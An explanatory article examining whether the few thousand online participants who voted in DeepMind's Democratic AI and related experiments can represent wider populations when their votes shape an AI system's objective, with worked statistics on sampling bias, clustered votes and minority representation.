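# How far small laboratory and online samples can represent a population when they set objectives for AI

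## What is being claimed when participants choose an AI system's objective?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns by trial and error needs a goal, which someone has to supply. Engineers call this goal the objective, a quantity that a computer can calculate and that training increases. The objective is easy to state for a chess program, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, but people don't agree on how a system should divide money among them. Some researchers have therefore let the participants in their experiments make part of the choice by voting, and have trained the system to win those votes.

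The leading case comes from DeepMind, an AI company in London. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) note that people hold many views, so it is unclear whose preferences an AI system should follow. They trained a system on what they call a democratic objective, rewarding it for designing policies that people would vote for. The policies were redistribution mechanisms, which are rules for paying a shared fund back to the players of a game. They write that this approach relieves AI researchers, who may be biased or unlike the wider population, of having to choose the goal themselves. *HCMD-zero* (2022) describes another system with the same kind of objective, in which participants play under two rules and vote for the one they want to play again.

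A few thousand people cast such votes, and whether they can represent the millions who did not is both a statistical and a political question.

### How votes become a training goal

In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the system tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well, repeating this many thousands of times. The designers decide how to score answers without telling the system what a good one looks like.

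People are too slow to score every attempt an AI system makes in training, so developers build a substitute for them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works for chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model to predict which answer people would pick. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the model predicts people would pick. Koster and colleagues similarly trained neural networks to imitate human players and rewarded their system for the votes these virtual players would cast. They then put the finished rule to a vote among new human participants. If both groups of participants are unusual in the same way, and this affects how they play or vote, the peculiarity can shape the rule and then help it win.

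In a majority vote between two options, the one with more than half the votes wins. With three options, the winner can depend on how the votes are counted. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of 23 ballots, each ranking options A, B and C, from which three well-known counting methods produce three different winners. The DeepMind experiments avoided this problem by offering two rules at a time.

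Participants also decided less than the phrase "choosing the objective" suggests. The researchers chose the game, the competing rules and the question on the ballot, and they decided that the majority should prevail. The votes determined which redistribution rule would score well within that setup.

### Samples and the people they stand for

Most of the statistical vocabulary comes from survey research. Statistics Canada's *Sources of data* gives the example of collecting the heights of 10 students in a class of 30, which is a sample survey. Measuring all 30 would be a census.

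The target population is the set of people the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about, here the 30 students. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* describes it as a finite number of well-defined units, so a census could, at least in principle, answer the question without error. A sampling frame is the list from which the researcher picks the sample. If she uses the class register, a student who joined yesterday and is not yet on it cannot be selected.

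In a random sample, also called a probability sample, chance determines who is included, as when a teacher estimates her students' average height by drawing ten names from a hat. Pfeffermann and Sverchkov, in *Use of nonprobability samples for official statistics, state of the art*, give the basic condition that every member of the population has a positive probability of inclusion. In a quota sample, the researcher fixes how many people of each kind to include, and someone uses their judgement to choose them, as when the teacher has to pick five boys and five girls and picks whichever she likes. A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to reach and willing, such as the ten students still in the building after basketball practice. Their average height will probably be too high as an estimate for all the students. This kind of error is called selection bias, and it arises because the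 people who take part differ from the others in what is being measured.

"Representative sample" is a more ambiguous term. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, find it used for typical cases, for a proportionate match between sample and population, and, more loosely, for coverage or accuracy. The proportionate match is the useful meaning here, but it requires saying which characteristics match. Five boys and five girls from basketball practice match an evenly mixed class by sex but not by height. Random selection has an advantage over quotas here. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Margaret Hogg, who held that only a random sample lets researchers generalize from the characteristics they have checked to those that nobody can check. This guarantee holds only on average, so a particular random sample can still match the population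 poorly.

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, settings, choices and measures. If the students share sweets generously in a ten-minute game, we can ask whether the class next door would too, and whether the same students would share their pocket money at home. Legitimacy is the quality of a decision that gives the people subject to it reason to accept it, even if they disagree. A student who voted against the class trip may accept it because her vote counted as much as everyone else's.

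### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who reports that "people chose the AI system's objective" may mean any of the following.

1. These participants preferred this rule.
2. The wider population would prefer it under the same conditions.
3. Someone may therefore apply the rule to that population.

The claim that these participants preferred the rule can be checked against the voting record. In the DeepMind experiments, 513 of 776 votes went to the AI-designed rule over one that shared the fund equally. The claim could be wrong if anyone voted twice, if the analysis left out games with inconvenient results, or if the summary doesn't match the question on the ballot. Participants voted for the rule they wanted to play again for money, which is not quite the same as voting for the fairest rule. The people who didn't take part have no bearing on whether the count is correct.

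The claim that the wider population would prefer the rule is a prediction about people nobody asked. In principle, researchers could test it by letting everybody play the game and counting the votes. Otherwise, they need to know how the participants came to be in the sample and whether whatever brought them there is connected with how they vote. For example, if people who do paid tasks online are younger than average, that matters only if younger people vote differently on redistribution. Finding out whether such a connection exists takes behavioural science, and researchers can then use statistics to work out what follows from it.

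Conitzer and colleagues propose judging a sample by the system it produces. A system trained on the sample's feedback should come sufficiently close to the one that feedback from everyone affected would have produced. Matching the population's age distribution is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet that standard. The phrase "under the same conditions" limits the prediction to the same game, stakes and rival rules.

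Inferring permission to apply the rule from participants' preference for it requires two unstated assumptions. The first is factual, that a preference formed in a game of 20 to 30 minutes, for at most £8, would survive when the rule governs wages or taxes. The second is a principle, that a population's preference for a rule entitles somebody to impose it. No survey can establish that principle. Even if a perfect census found 60 per cent of a country in favour of a rule that works by taking from the other 40 per cent, whether anyone may act on that preference would still be a question for political philosophy. Permission can also exist without the preference, as when an elected parliament passes a tax that no majority would have chosen in an experiment.

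Koster and colleagues are careful about this last step. They acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at the expense of a minority, and they call it a research methodology, "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere". They are less careful about the prediction, writing of a mechanism that "humans" prefer without limiting the claim to a place or time, although they recruited from two online platforms in the UK and the USA. They also compare their votes with the democratic tools societies use to elect representatives. The comparison is strained because the participants got their votes by accepting a paid task, not, as citizens do, by belonging to the community that will live under the result.

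People were treating a good sample as a political mandate before AI. In the 1930s and 1940s George Gallup, a founder of modern opinion polling, promoted his surveys as "sampling referenda" that would restore the voice of the common man. Chasalow and Levy point out that the polls had close links to market research and served businesses, newspapers and parties. They conclude that even an inclusive sample does not guarantee anyone power over how others use the data.

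### Why a large sample can still be wrong

Gallup made his name by correctly predicting the winner of the 1936 American presidential election, which the *Literary Digest*, a weekly magazine with a good record of forecasts, got wrong. The magazine mailed about 10 million postcard ballots and got nearly 2.4 million back. It forecast 54 per cent for the Republican challenger, Alf Landon, and 41 per cent for President Franklin Roosevelt, according to *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012). Roosevelt won with 61 per cent. Many accounts give Landon's forecast as 57 per cent, and *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll* (Chance, Kerr and Palmer) explains that this figure leaves out the minor candidates. Course notes at DePaul University put Gallup's sample at 50,000 people. He selected them by quota rather than at random, and his last poll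 still had Roosevelt about seven points too low.

Lusinchi argues that the *Digest* poll failed more because of who returned their ballots than because of its mailing list, which textbooks usually blame. The list came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, so it leaned towards the well-off. Lusinchi reweighted a Gallup survey of May 1937 that had asked people whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. He estimates that, counting only the two main candidates, 566 of every 1,000 people on the list favoured Roosevelt and 434 favoured Landon, so a full return would have predicted the right winner. But about 18 per cent of the Roosevelt supporters returned their ballots, against 31 per cent of the Landon supporters. That gives roughly 102 ballots for Roosevelt and 136 for Landon, or 57 per cent for Landon. Mailing twice as many ballots at the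 same return rates would have doubled both counts without changing that percentage.

Lusinchi attributes 5.9 points of the 19.6-point error in Roosevelt's two-party share to the list and 13.7 to the people who did not reply. He does not treat this split as final. The 1937 survey was itself a quota sample, and 64 per cent of those in it who had received a ballot claimed to have returned it, when the true rate was 24 per cent. The editors had already seen this problem in 1932, when, as they recalled in their article (reprinted by History Matters), too few ballots came back from Democratic voters in Massachusetts and Rhode Island. They still printed the 1936 figures "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted".

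The size of a sample governs the luck of the draw. In a random sample the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so four times as many people halve it. Composition governs an error that does not shrink in this way. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, use an equation that holds both:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

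N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, and σ measures how much people's answers vary. ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that answer ends up in the sample. If a population of 250 million is evenly split on a yes-or-no question and 250,000 people are surveyed, σ is one half and the square root is about 32, so a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of 16 percentage points. In a random draw, the correlation would typically be about 0.00006 and the error about a tenth of a percentage point.

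In the spring of 2021, a survey that recruited through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination. Bradley and colleagues found that by mid-May it overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. An online panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. Both had the same target population, but the Facebook survey sampled from the site's active users, while the panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets to members without internet access. The Facebook team adjusted its results for age and gender but not education, so people with no schooling beyond high school made up 21 per cent of the adjusted sample, compared with 39 per cent of the population.

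*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the designers of the Facebook survey, argues that no single number can sum up a survey's fitness for every purpose, and that the Facebook survey remained useful for tasks such as deciding where to send resources. The evidence for that use is mixed, since the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate barely agreed with the official ranking in March 2021 (rank correlation 0.31) but agreed fairly well by May (0.78).

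Their general point does apply to votes about AI systems. A sample can identify the majority's choice between two rules as long as its error is smaller than the winner's lead over 50 per cent. The AI-designed rule took about 66 per cent of the votes against equal sharing, so the sample could overstate its support by 15 points and most of the wider population would still prefer it. Its strongest rival paid players according to the fraction of their own coins they put in. Against that rule, the AI-designed rule won 951 of 1,744 votes, or 54.5 per cent, so an overstatement of five points would reverse the result.

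## What did the four-player experiments do, and who took part?

The people who cast these votes played an investment game online in groups of four. In each round, every player receives an endowment of coins, chooses how many to put into a shared fund, and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6 before the redistribution mechanism divides it among the players. Economists call this a public goods game and have long used it to study when people cooperate and when they let others contribute instead.

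One player in each group, the head player, receives 10 coins a round. The other three, the tail players, each receive the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. The shorthand (10, 2, 2, 2) describes a group whose tail players each receive 2 coins. Koster and colleagues assigned the head and tail positions at random and kept them fixed for the whole session.

Every coin in the fund becomes 1.6 coins, so the group earns most when everyone contributes everything. Whether a player gains by contributing depends on the rule for dividing the fund.

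### Three rules for sharing the fund

Koster and colleagues compared the rule their AI system designed with three simpler ones, which they named after positions in political philosophy. In the formulas below, c is a player's contribution, e is that player's endowment, C is the sum of the four contributions, and P is the sum of the four fractions c/e.

- Strict egalitarian: payout = 1.6 × C/4. Everyone gets the same, whatever they put in.
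- Libertarian: payout = 1.6 × c. Players get their own coins back with the growth added, so nobody shares anything.
- Liberal egalitarian: payout = 1.6 × C × (c/e)/P. What counts is the fraction of the endowment that a player gives, so someone who gives 2 coins out of 2 gets as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10. The idea is that people should answer for their choices but not for starting out with less.

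When all four endowments are equal, the liberal egalitarian formula reduces to the libertarian one.

If the head player in a (10, 2, 2, 2) group gives 5 coins and each tail player gives 2, their 11 coins grow to a fund of 17.6. The head player also keeps his other 5 coins.

| Rule | Payout to head player | Payout to each tail player | Head player's total | Each tail player's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
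| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

If the head player keeps all 10 coins instead, the fund is only 9.6. He ends the round with 12.4 coins rather than 9.4 under strict egalitarian sharing, and with 10 rather than 7.5 under the liberal egalitarian rule. He gains from contributing only under the libertarian rule. When he contributes nothing, the tail players' payout under the liberal egalitarian rule falls from 5.0 to 3.2. They have three of the four votes, but he has 10 of the group's 16 coins and can withhold them if a rule takes too much from him, which would leave little to share.

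Real players behaved much as you would expect from this arithmetic. In Experiment 1, Koster and colleagues recorded how 756 people contributed under the three rules. Contributions declined over the ten rounds under strict egalitarian sharing and rose under the libertarian rule. In unequal groups under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players quickly learned to contribute, while head players' contributions stayed flat and were lower when the other players were poorer. The 756 people also voted in a contest involving an earlier version of the AI-designed rule, but Koster and colleagues did not report those votes.

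### From pilot games to an AI-designed rule

The virtual players that stood in for people during training learned from data on about 4,000 pilot participants. Each virtual player used what all the players had, contributed and received in the current round to predict how many coins one of them would contribute next. Koster and colleagues checked the predictions against the play of 384 new people.

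The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes the pilot data more fully than the published paper. The data cover 4,809 ten-round games, and the most common unequal endowment was (10, 5, 4, 3), which the final experiments did not use. In 2,491 games, all four players stayed to the end. In the other 2,318, or 48 per cent, at least one person dropped out and was replaced by a program that made random choices. The published paper mentions only "a handful" of games with dropouts. The researchers left the program's moves out of the training data but kept those of the people playing alongside it. The virtual players therefore learned about cooperation partly from people who had a partner choosing at random.

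Virtual players also needed a way to vote. Koster and colleagues had noticed in the pilots that people's votes depended most on their relative payout, meaning what they got from the fund divided by their endowment. They turned this into a formula for the probability that a virtual player votes for rule A over rule B:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × d))

Here d is the player's total relative payout over ten rounds under A, minus the same total under B. If the rules pay equally well, d is 0 and the player is equally likely to vote for either. If d is 1, the probability of a vote for A is about 80 per cent. A head player needs 10 extra coins over the whole game to reach that point, while a tail player with an endowment of 2 needs only 2. Under this formula, the poorest players need the fewest extra coins to win over, and they also cast the most votes.

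Before training, the researchers looked for the rule that would be hardest to beat. They defined a family of rules with two parameters. One sets how far payouts depend on the fraction of the endowment given rather than the number of coins, and the other sets how far they depend on a player's own contributions rather than those of the others. The three simple rules are particular settings of these parameters. The liberal egalitarian rule won a tournament with virtual players as voters, so the researchers used it as the rival in training.

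The AI system then designed a way to divide the fund. In each round, it received the four players' endowments and contributions and calculated each player's share. Training adjusted the system 10,000 times, using 2,048 simulated votes each time, or about 20 million in total. The researchers repeated the cycle of collecting data, modelling players and training, then froze the result, which they call the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism (HCRM).

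Like the liberal egalitarian rule, HCRM rewards players for the fraction of their endowment that they contribute. It differs mainly in paying almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. A head player who gives 1 coin out of 10 can expect almost nothing from the fund, as can a tail player who gives 1 out of 8. The system has no memory, so earlier rounds don't affect its payouts, and the researchers could draw the entire rule as a chart of contributions against payouts.

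Koster and colleagues conclude that people in this kind of dilemma prefer rules that penalise free riders, the players who contribute little and benefit from what others put in. This is a reasonable conclusion about the participants in these games, but whether it applies to people in general depends on how typical the pilot players were in how they contributed and in what influenced their votes.

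### How people voted

In the final tests, a session began with ten practice rounds in which everyone received an equal share of the fund. The group then played ten rounds under HCRM and ten under a rival rule, in an order that varied between groups. Players knew the rules only as referee A and referee B, and nobody explained how either one worked. After that, each player voted for the referee they wanted for four more paid rounds.

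Each group's referee was chosen by a lottery weighted by its members' votes. If three players chose referee A and one chose referee B, the group had a 75 per cent chance of getting A. Players therefore had no reason to vote against their real preference. The majorities that Koster and colleagues report come from adding up votes across all the groups. Within a group, a majority did not by itself decide the outcome.

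HCRM won 66 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent (450 of 740) against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. It beat the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules at every level of inequality, but its results against the liberal egalitarian rule were less consistent, as the counts in the preprint show. The last column of the table gives HCRM's share of votes from virtual players in the same match-up.

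| Endowments | Votes for HCRM over liberal egalitarian | Share | Share among virtual players |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 162 of 372 | 43.5% | 51.3% |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 172 of 332 | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 191 of 328 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 186 of 364 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 240 of 372 | 64.5% | 51.9% |

In the published paper, Koster and colleagues give HCRM's share of the vote "under the most unequal conditions" as 47.4 per cent and find no reliable difference between it and the liberal egalitarian rule. That figure pools the (10, 2, 2, 2) and (10, 4, 4, 4) groups. In the (10, 2, 2, 2) groups alone, which were the most unequal, the liberal egalitarian rule won with 56.5 per cent of the votes. The published significance test was also one-sided, so it could show that HCRM had done better than its rival but not that it had done worse.

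Much of HCRM's overall lead came from groups with no inequality. Without the (10, 10, 10, 10) groups, HCRM has 711 of 1,396 votes, or 50.9 per cent, so participants in unequal groups were almost evenly split between HCRM and its strongest rival. Running more equal groups would have raised HCRM's overall vote share, and running fewer would have lowered it, even if participants' preferences had stayed the same.

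The equal groups also contain an accidental repetition of the experiment. The libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules pay out identically when endowments are equal, so two separate sets of people voted on the same choice. HCRM won about 60 per cent of the votes in one set (79 of 132) and 64.5 per cent in the other. This gap is unsurprising, particularly as the four members of a group vote after playing the same game.

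The virtual players' votes did not predict any of the variation between conditions. They split almost evenly every time, while the human share ranged from 43.5 to 64.5 per cent. Koster and colleagues' analysis of the human votes gives part of the reason. Relative payout helped to predict votes in contests with every rival, but an unmeasured factor also favoured HCRM against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. Training needed only a rough guide to what people like, and HCRM won most of its contests, but the virtual voters represented the participants poorly in the contest that the system had trained for.

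Self-interest explains a good deal of the voting. Before the final rounds, players answered seven questions about the two referees, such as which was fairer and which was more lenient. Their answer about which referee would leave them better off was the best predictor of their vote. Views about fairness also predicted votes, but less strongly. A vote for HCRM was therefore partly a judgement about a good rule for the group, but largely one about the voter's own earnings in a randomly assigned position.

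Two further experiments tested whether the AI system needed data from people, and whether people could perform its task. In Experiment 3, the researchers trained a second system on simulated "rational" players, which adjust their contributions to maximise their own return. The resulting rule paid mainly the tail players. Real head players soon stopped contributing, the group earned less, and 421 of 736 participants preferred HCRM. In groups with equal endowments, the two rules did about equally well, with 71 of 148 votes for HCRM. Human data therefore affected the rule, at least where players were unequal. This supports the method, but it also means that data from different people might have produced a different rule.

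For Experiment 4, the researchers recruited 61 people who had played before and trained them for up to an hour to divide the fund. These referees were paid £2 for every vote they won. New groups, 244 people in all, then played one (10, 4, 4, 4) game under a human referee and another under HCRM. HCRM won 62.4 per cent of the votes. The human referees responded less to what players contributed and gave too little to tail players who contributed generously. However, they had practised on only a few games with virtual players, while HCRM had trained on millions.

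### Who the participants were

Over about eight months, Koster and colleagues recruited British and American users from two websites where people do small tasks for money, identified in the preprint as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Players received a fixed fee and a bonus that depended on the coins they earned. The researchers set the exchange rate between coins and pounds so that the stakes were about the same, on average, in rich and poor groups.

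The researchers recorded no personal information, so the participants' ages, incomes, schooling and votes in real elections are unknown. This protects participants' privacy, but it prevents anyone from comparing the sample with the British or American population or giving more weight to the kinds of people it has too few of, both of which survey researchers rely on. Nor can anyone find out whether, for instance, older and younger players voted differently.

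The researchers acknowledge that they could not guarantee each participant was a different person. They kept lists to stop people from joining twice, but they had no identifiers and used two platforms, so someone with an account on both could have played once on each.

The game also filtered out participants during play. Players had two minutes to respond to most screens, and a program that made random choices replaced anyone who ran out of time twice. The researchers left any game with such a replacement out of the main analysis, so one person with a bad connection or a crying child could cause three other people's votes to be excluded.

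Koster and colleagues report a total of 4,776 participants for Experiments 1 to 3, but the sizes they give for the individual experiments (756, 2,508 and 736) add up to 4,000. The difference of 776 is exactly the number of people who voted in the contest between HCRM and the strict egalitarian rule. The stated size of Experiment 2 may leave out that contest, because the vote counts in the preprint for the other two contests, 1,768 for the liberal egalitarian rule and 740 for the libertarian rule, add up to 2,508. The published count for the liberal egalitarian contest is 1,744, which is 24 lower than in the preprint.

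| Part of the study | People |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1, contributions under three rules | 756 |
| Experiment 2, HCRM against strict egalitarian | 776 |
| Experiment 2, HCRM against libertarian | 740 |
| Experiment 2, HCRM against liberal egalitarian | 1,768 |
| Experiment 3, HCRM against the "rational" rule | 736 |
| Total | 4,776 |

This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic; Koster and colleagues do not state it. If it is right, the total is correct and the figure for Experiment 2 leaves out one of its three contests. The 24 extra voters (equivalent to six groups) would lower HCRM's share against the liberal egalitarian rule from 54.5 to 53.8 per cent. HCRM would still win, but its already small lead would shrink slightly.

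Most of the people whose behaviour shaped HCRM were pilot participants, who never voted on the finished rule. If HCRM represents anyone, it represents two groups of online workers, one whose behaviour shaped the rule and another that approved it.

### Two later experiments with similar participants

The virtual players in the Democratic AI experiments were trained on data from people playing under other rules, and people change how they play when the rule changes. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this field by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), describes this problem as a paradox, because researchers need a good model of people to design a good rule, but they need people to play under that rule before they can build the model.

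*HCMD-zero*, the related DeepMind system, deals with this by repeatedly recruiting new people. The researchers began with a random rule, had groups of four play two games under it, and asked each player which game they preferred. Since the rule was the same both times, the games differed only in how people played. The researchers used these preferences to train virtual players and an improved rule, then recruited new groups to play under that rule. Seven rounds took 414 groups, or 1,656 people from a crowdsourcing platform, and cost about $40,000. The extra rounds of recruiting were useful because virtual players from early rounds became steadily worse at predicting how later groups would behave.

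The final rule is much like HCRM, paying little or nothing to players who give a small fraction of their endowment. The method produced it without a human-designed rule to train against and with about a quarter as many games. In a test with new participants, the rule won 54.3 per cent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. *HCMD-zero* reports a p-value below 0.06 for this result, which means that if people had no preference between the rules, chance would produce a result at least this favourable less than 6 per cent of the time. The usual threshold is 5 per cent. Tacchetti and colleagues later call the rule "more popular" than strong baselines designed by people, but one narrow win over one baseline is too little evidence for that claim.

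Two different training methods led to similar rules, which makes it less likely that HCRM's threshold is a quirk of one training run. But the agreement is weak evidence about whether other populations would want the same thing, because both studies drew on crowdsourcing participants and used the same game. If online workers are unusually hard on free riders, both rules would reflect that.

A third experiment, reported in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), used a different game and had a different goal. Groups of four shared a pool that started with 200 units. In each round the rule allocated units from the pool to the players, who chose how much to keep and how much to give back. Whatever they gave back grew by 40 per cent, but the pool could never exceed 200 units, and once it was empty the game was effectively over.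 The game is a simplified version of a fishery, which recovers if people leave enough fish in the water.

The researchers trained this system to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game, and did not use votes in its training. In the first test, with 40 groups for each rule, it produced a far larger total than any of three simple rules. It cut off players who gave nothing back, but only for a few rounds, and became more generous as the pool filled. The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated this behaviour. It shares almost entirely in proportion to what players gave back in the last round, and moves towards equal shares only when the pool is nearly full.

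In a later test with 80 groups for each rule, a retrained AI system earned players slightly more in total than the simple rule, but participants clearly preferred the simple rule. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were keener to play under it again. So participants would not have chosen the system that was best at the researchers' objective, which is the kind of gap a democratic objective is meant to close. The comparison isn't quite fair to the AI system, though, because the researchers explained to players how the simple rule worked but told those under the AI system only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The simple rule also produced more equal earnings, so it is hard to tell whether players liked the explanation or the outcome.

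This experiment was as large as the Democratic AI study, with 4,952 people in the final dataset, and its participants were similar. All came from Prolific and lived in the UK or the USA, and the researchers again collected no demographic data. They say they do not know whether their results extend beyond this group, or whether the rule works better for people of one age or gender than another. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on all three experiments, observe that anyone training an AI system on people's preferences must decide which groups to sample. So far these experiments have sampled paid volunteers on crowdsourcing websites.

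## How much certainty do a few thousand votes in groups of four carry?

Even if a lottery had picked the participants, giving everyone in the target population the same chance, their vote would still differ slightly from the population's view, because another draw would have picked other people. Statisticians call this chance error and can calculate how large it is likely to be. Self-selection may add a separate error.

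### The margin of error when votes come in fours

The closest contest is the most useful one to check. HCRM won 951 of 1,744 votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, or 54.5 per cent. Researchers usually express chance error as a 95 per cent confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times with new random samples and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the population's true figure. For a share p of n independent votes, the interval is

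p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here the square root is 0.0119, or 1.19 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 2.3 points. The interval therefore runs from 52.2 to 56.9 per cent, entirely above half. The formula does not include the size of the population. As long as the population is much larger than the sample, a random sample of 1,744 people gives about as precise an estimate for the United States as for Luxembourg.

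The formula assumes that votes are independent. These were not, because the 1,744 voters played in 436 groups, and the members of each group voted on the same two games. Suppose the head player in a (10, 4, 4, 4) group contributes nothing while HCRM is in charge. Even if the three tail players contribute everything, the fund is 19.2 coins instead of 35.2. All three may then vote for the other rule, though they would have voted for HCRM if the head player had been more generous.

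The usual correction starts from r, the correlation between the votes of two members of the same group. If r is 0, one member's vote is no guide to another's. If r is 1, all four always vote alike. The variance of a group's vote total is the sum of 4 equal terms, one for each voter, and 12 terms for the pairs (there are 6 pairs, and each counts twice). A pair's term is r times as large as a voter's. The sum is therefore 4 + 12r instead of 4, and dividing by 4 gives the factor by which grouping inflates the variance:

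design effect = 1 + 3r

The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect. At r = 0.3, the design effect is 1.9 and the margin rises from 2.3 to 3.2 points. At r = 1, the design effect is 4, the margin doubles to 4.7 points, and the interval reaches 50 per cent. The 1,744 votes would then provide no more information than 436 votes, one from each group.

| Contest | HCRM's share | 95% interval, r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 1 |
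|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.1% | 62.8–69.4 | 61.5–70.7 | 59.4–72.8 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 57.3–64.3 | 56.0–65.7 | 53.8–67.8 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 52.2–56.9 | 51.3–57.8 | 49.9–59.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian, (10, 10, 10, 10) only | 64.5% | 59.7–69.4 | 57.8–71.2 | 54.8–74.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian, (10, 2, 2, 2) only | 43.5% | 38.5–48.6 | 36.6–50.5 | 33.5–53.6 |
| Liberal egalitarian, all unequal groups | 50.9% | 48.3–53.6 | 47.3–54.5 | 45.7–56.2 |

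The values 0.3 and 1 are illustrative. Koster and colleagues do not report r, but anyone could calculate it from their public data. HCRM's wins over the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules hold even in the worst case. Its overall win over the liberal egalitarian rule holds unless r is above about 0.92. With the preprint's count of 1,768 voters, the interval would reach 50 per cent at an r of about 0.55.

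The results for unequal groups are much less certain. Taken together, they fit a small majority for either rule, even if every vote was independent. The liberal egalitarian rule won in the (10, 2, 2, 2) groups, and the 95 per cent interval for its share of the vote excludes 50 per cent if votes were independent, but not at r = 0.3. This is also one of five conditions that a reader might pick out, and with five separate 95 per cent intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true figure is about 23 per cent.

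Votes within a group can also be negatively correlated. A rule that takes money from the head player to pay the tail players gives them opposing interests in the vote. If every head player voted for one rule and every tail player for the other, each group would split three to one, r would be −1/3, and group totals would not vary. In unequal groups, this conflict of interest counteracts any positive correlation from having shared a game, so the net correlation could be small.

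### How the researchers allowed for grouping

Koster and colleagues warn that an ordinary test, which treats votes as independent, could overstate the strength of the result, so they used a group-level permutation test instead. It starts from the assumption that people have no preference between the rules, in which case a group that voted three to one for HCRM could just as easily have voted three to one against it. For each group, a computer randomly either leaves all four votes alone or reverses them all, then adds up HCRM's votes across the groups. It repeats this 10,000 times. If hardly any of these totals are as high as the real one, chance is a poor explanation of the result.

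Against the liberal egalitarian rule, chance produced a total of 951 or more in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. A one-sided probability that low requires a result about 3.1 standard errors above an even split. If votes had been independent, the result would have been 3.8 standard errors above. The design effect was therefore at most about 1.5, and the correlation r at most about 0.17. This estimate is worked back from a rounded figure, but it suggests that 0.3 is pessimistic for this contest as a whole. The correlation could still be higher in some conditions, such as the equal groups, where nobody has a head player's reasons to disagree.

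Koster and colleagues were less strict about the experiment with human referees. In the preprint, they report that HCRM won 62.2 per cent of 172 votes in the 43 games that all four players finished, and they use an ordinary binomial test. The margin of error is 7.2 points if the votes were independent, as that test assumes, and 10 points if votes within a group were correlated at r = 0.3. With the wider margin, HCRM would still be ahead, but its true share could be barely above half.

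The 20 million simulated votes used in training do not narrow any of these intervals, because they came from virtual players modelled on a few thousand people, and running the model for longer does not add people. The votes in the final tests came from new participants. A rule trained to please one set of voters will tend to do better with them than with anyone else, so its training score would have been an overestimate.

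### Where a minority ends up

A large random sample contains minorities in about the same proportion as the population. Of 4,776 people, about 478 would belong to a minority that makes up 10 per cent of the population. But they would be scattered across 1,194 games of four, and few would play with another member of their group. The chance that a random group of four has no member of the minority is 0.9⁴, or 65.6 per cent.

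| Minority members in a group of four | Probability | Expected groups out of 1,194 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.61% | 783 |
| One | 29.16% | 348 |
| Two | 4.86% | 58 |
| Three or four | 0.37% | 4 |

The US Supreme Court considered the same arithmetic in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), when it ruled that five people were too few for a criminal jury. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a 10 per cent minority would be missing from 28.2 per cent of randomly chosen 12-member juries and 53.1 per cent of six-member ones. He also cited research that people in a minority are more likely to stick to their view when at least one other person shares it. At least two members of such a minority would be present in about 34 per cent of 12-member juries, 11 per cent of six-member juries and 5 per cent of groups of four.

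The players in the DeepMind games voted separately and could not persuade one another, unlike jurors, who argue until they agree on a verdict. The researchers added up the votes across groups, so a 10 per cent minority would still have cast about 10 per cent of the total. They had little chance to observe how the game went when members of the minority dominated a group.

Suppose one person in ten refuses to contribute under any rule that pays some players more per coin than others. One such person in a group of four would make the fund a little smaller. Three could leave it nearly empty, and HCRM would then have little to share, however well it divided the money. Only about 4 of the 1,194 groups would contain three such people, including one or two of the 436 groups that compared HCRM with the liberal egalitarian rule. If everyone in two such groups voted against HCRM, that would be 8 of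 1,744 votes, too few to notice in the total.

The omission matters because people don't live in random groups of four. In a town where a national minority makes up 70 per cent of residents, 65 per cent of random groups would contain three or four of its members. A national average is a poor guide to that town because it comes almost entirely from kinds of groups that are uncommon there. Researchers can't fix this by giving minority members' votes more weight, since most of those votes were about games played with three members of the majority. They would need to recruit groups with different mixtures of people and watch them play.

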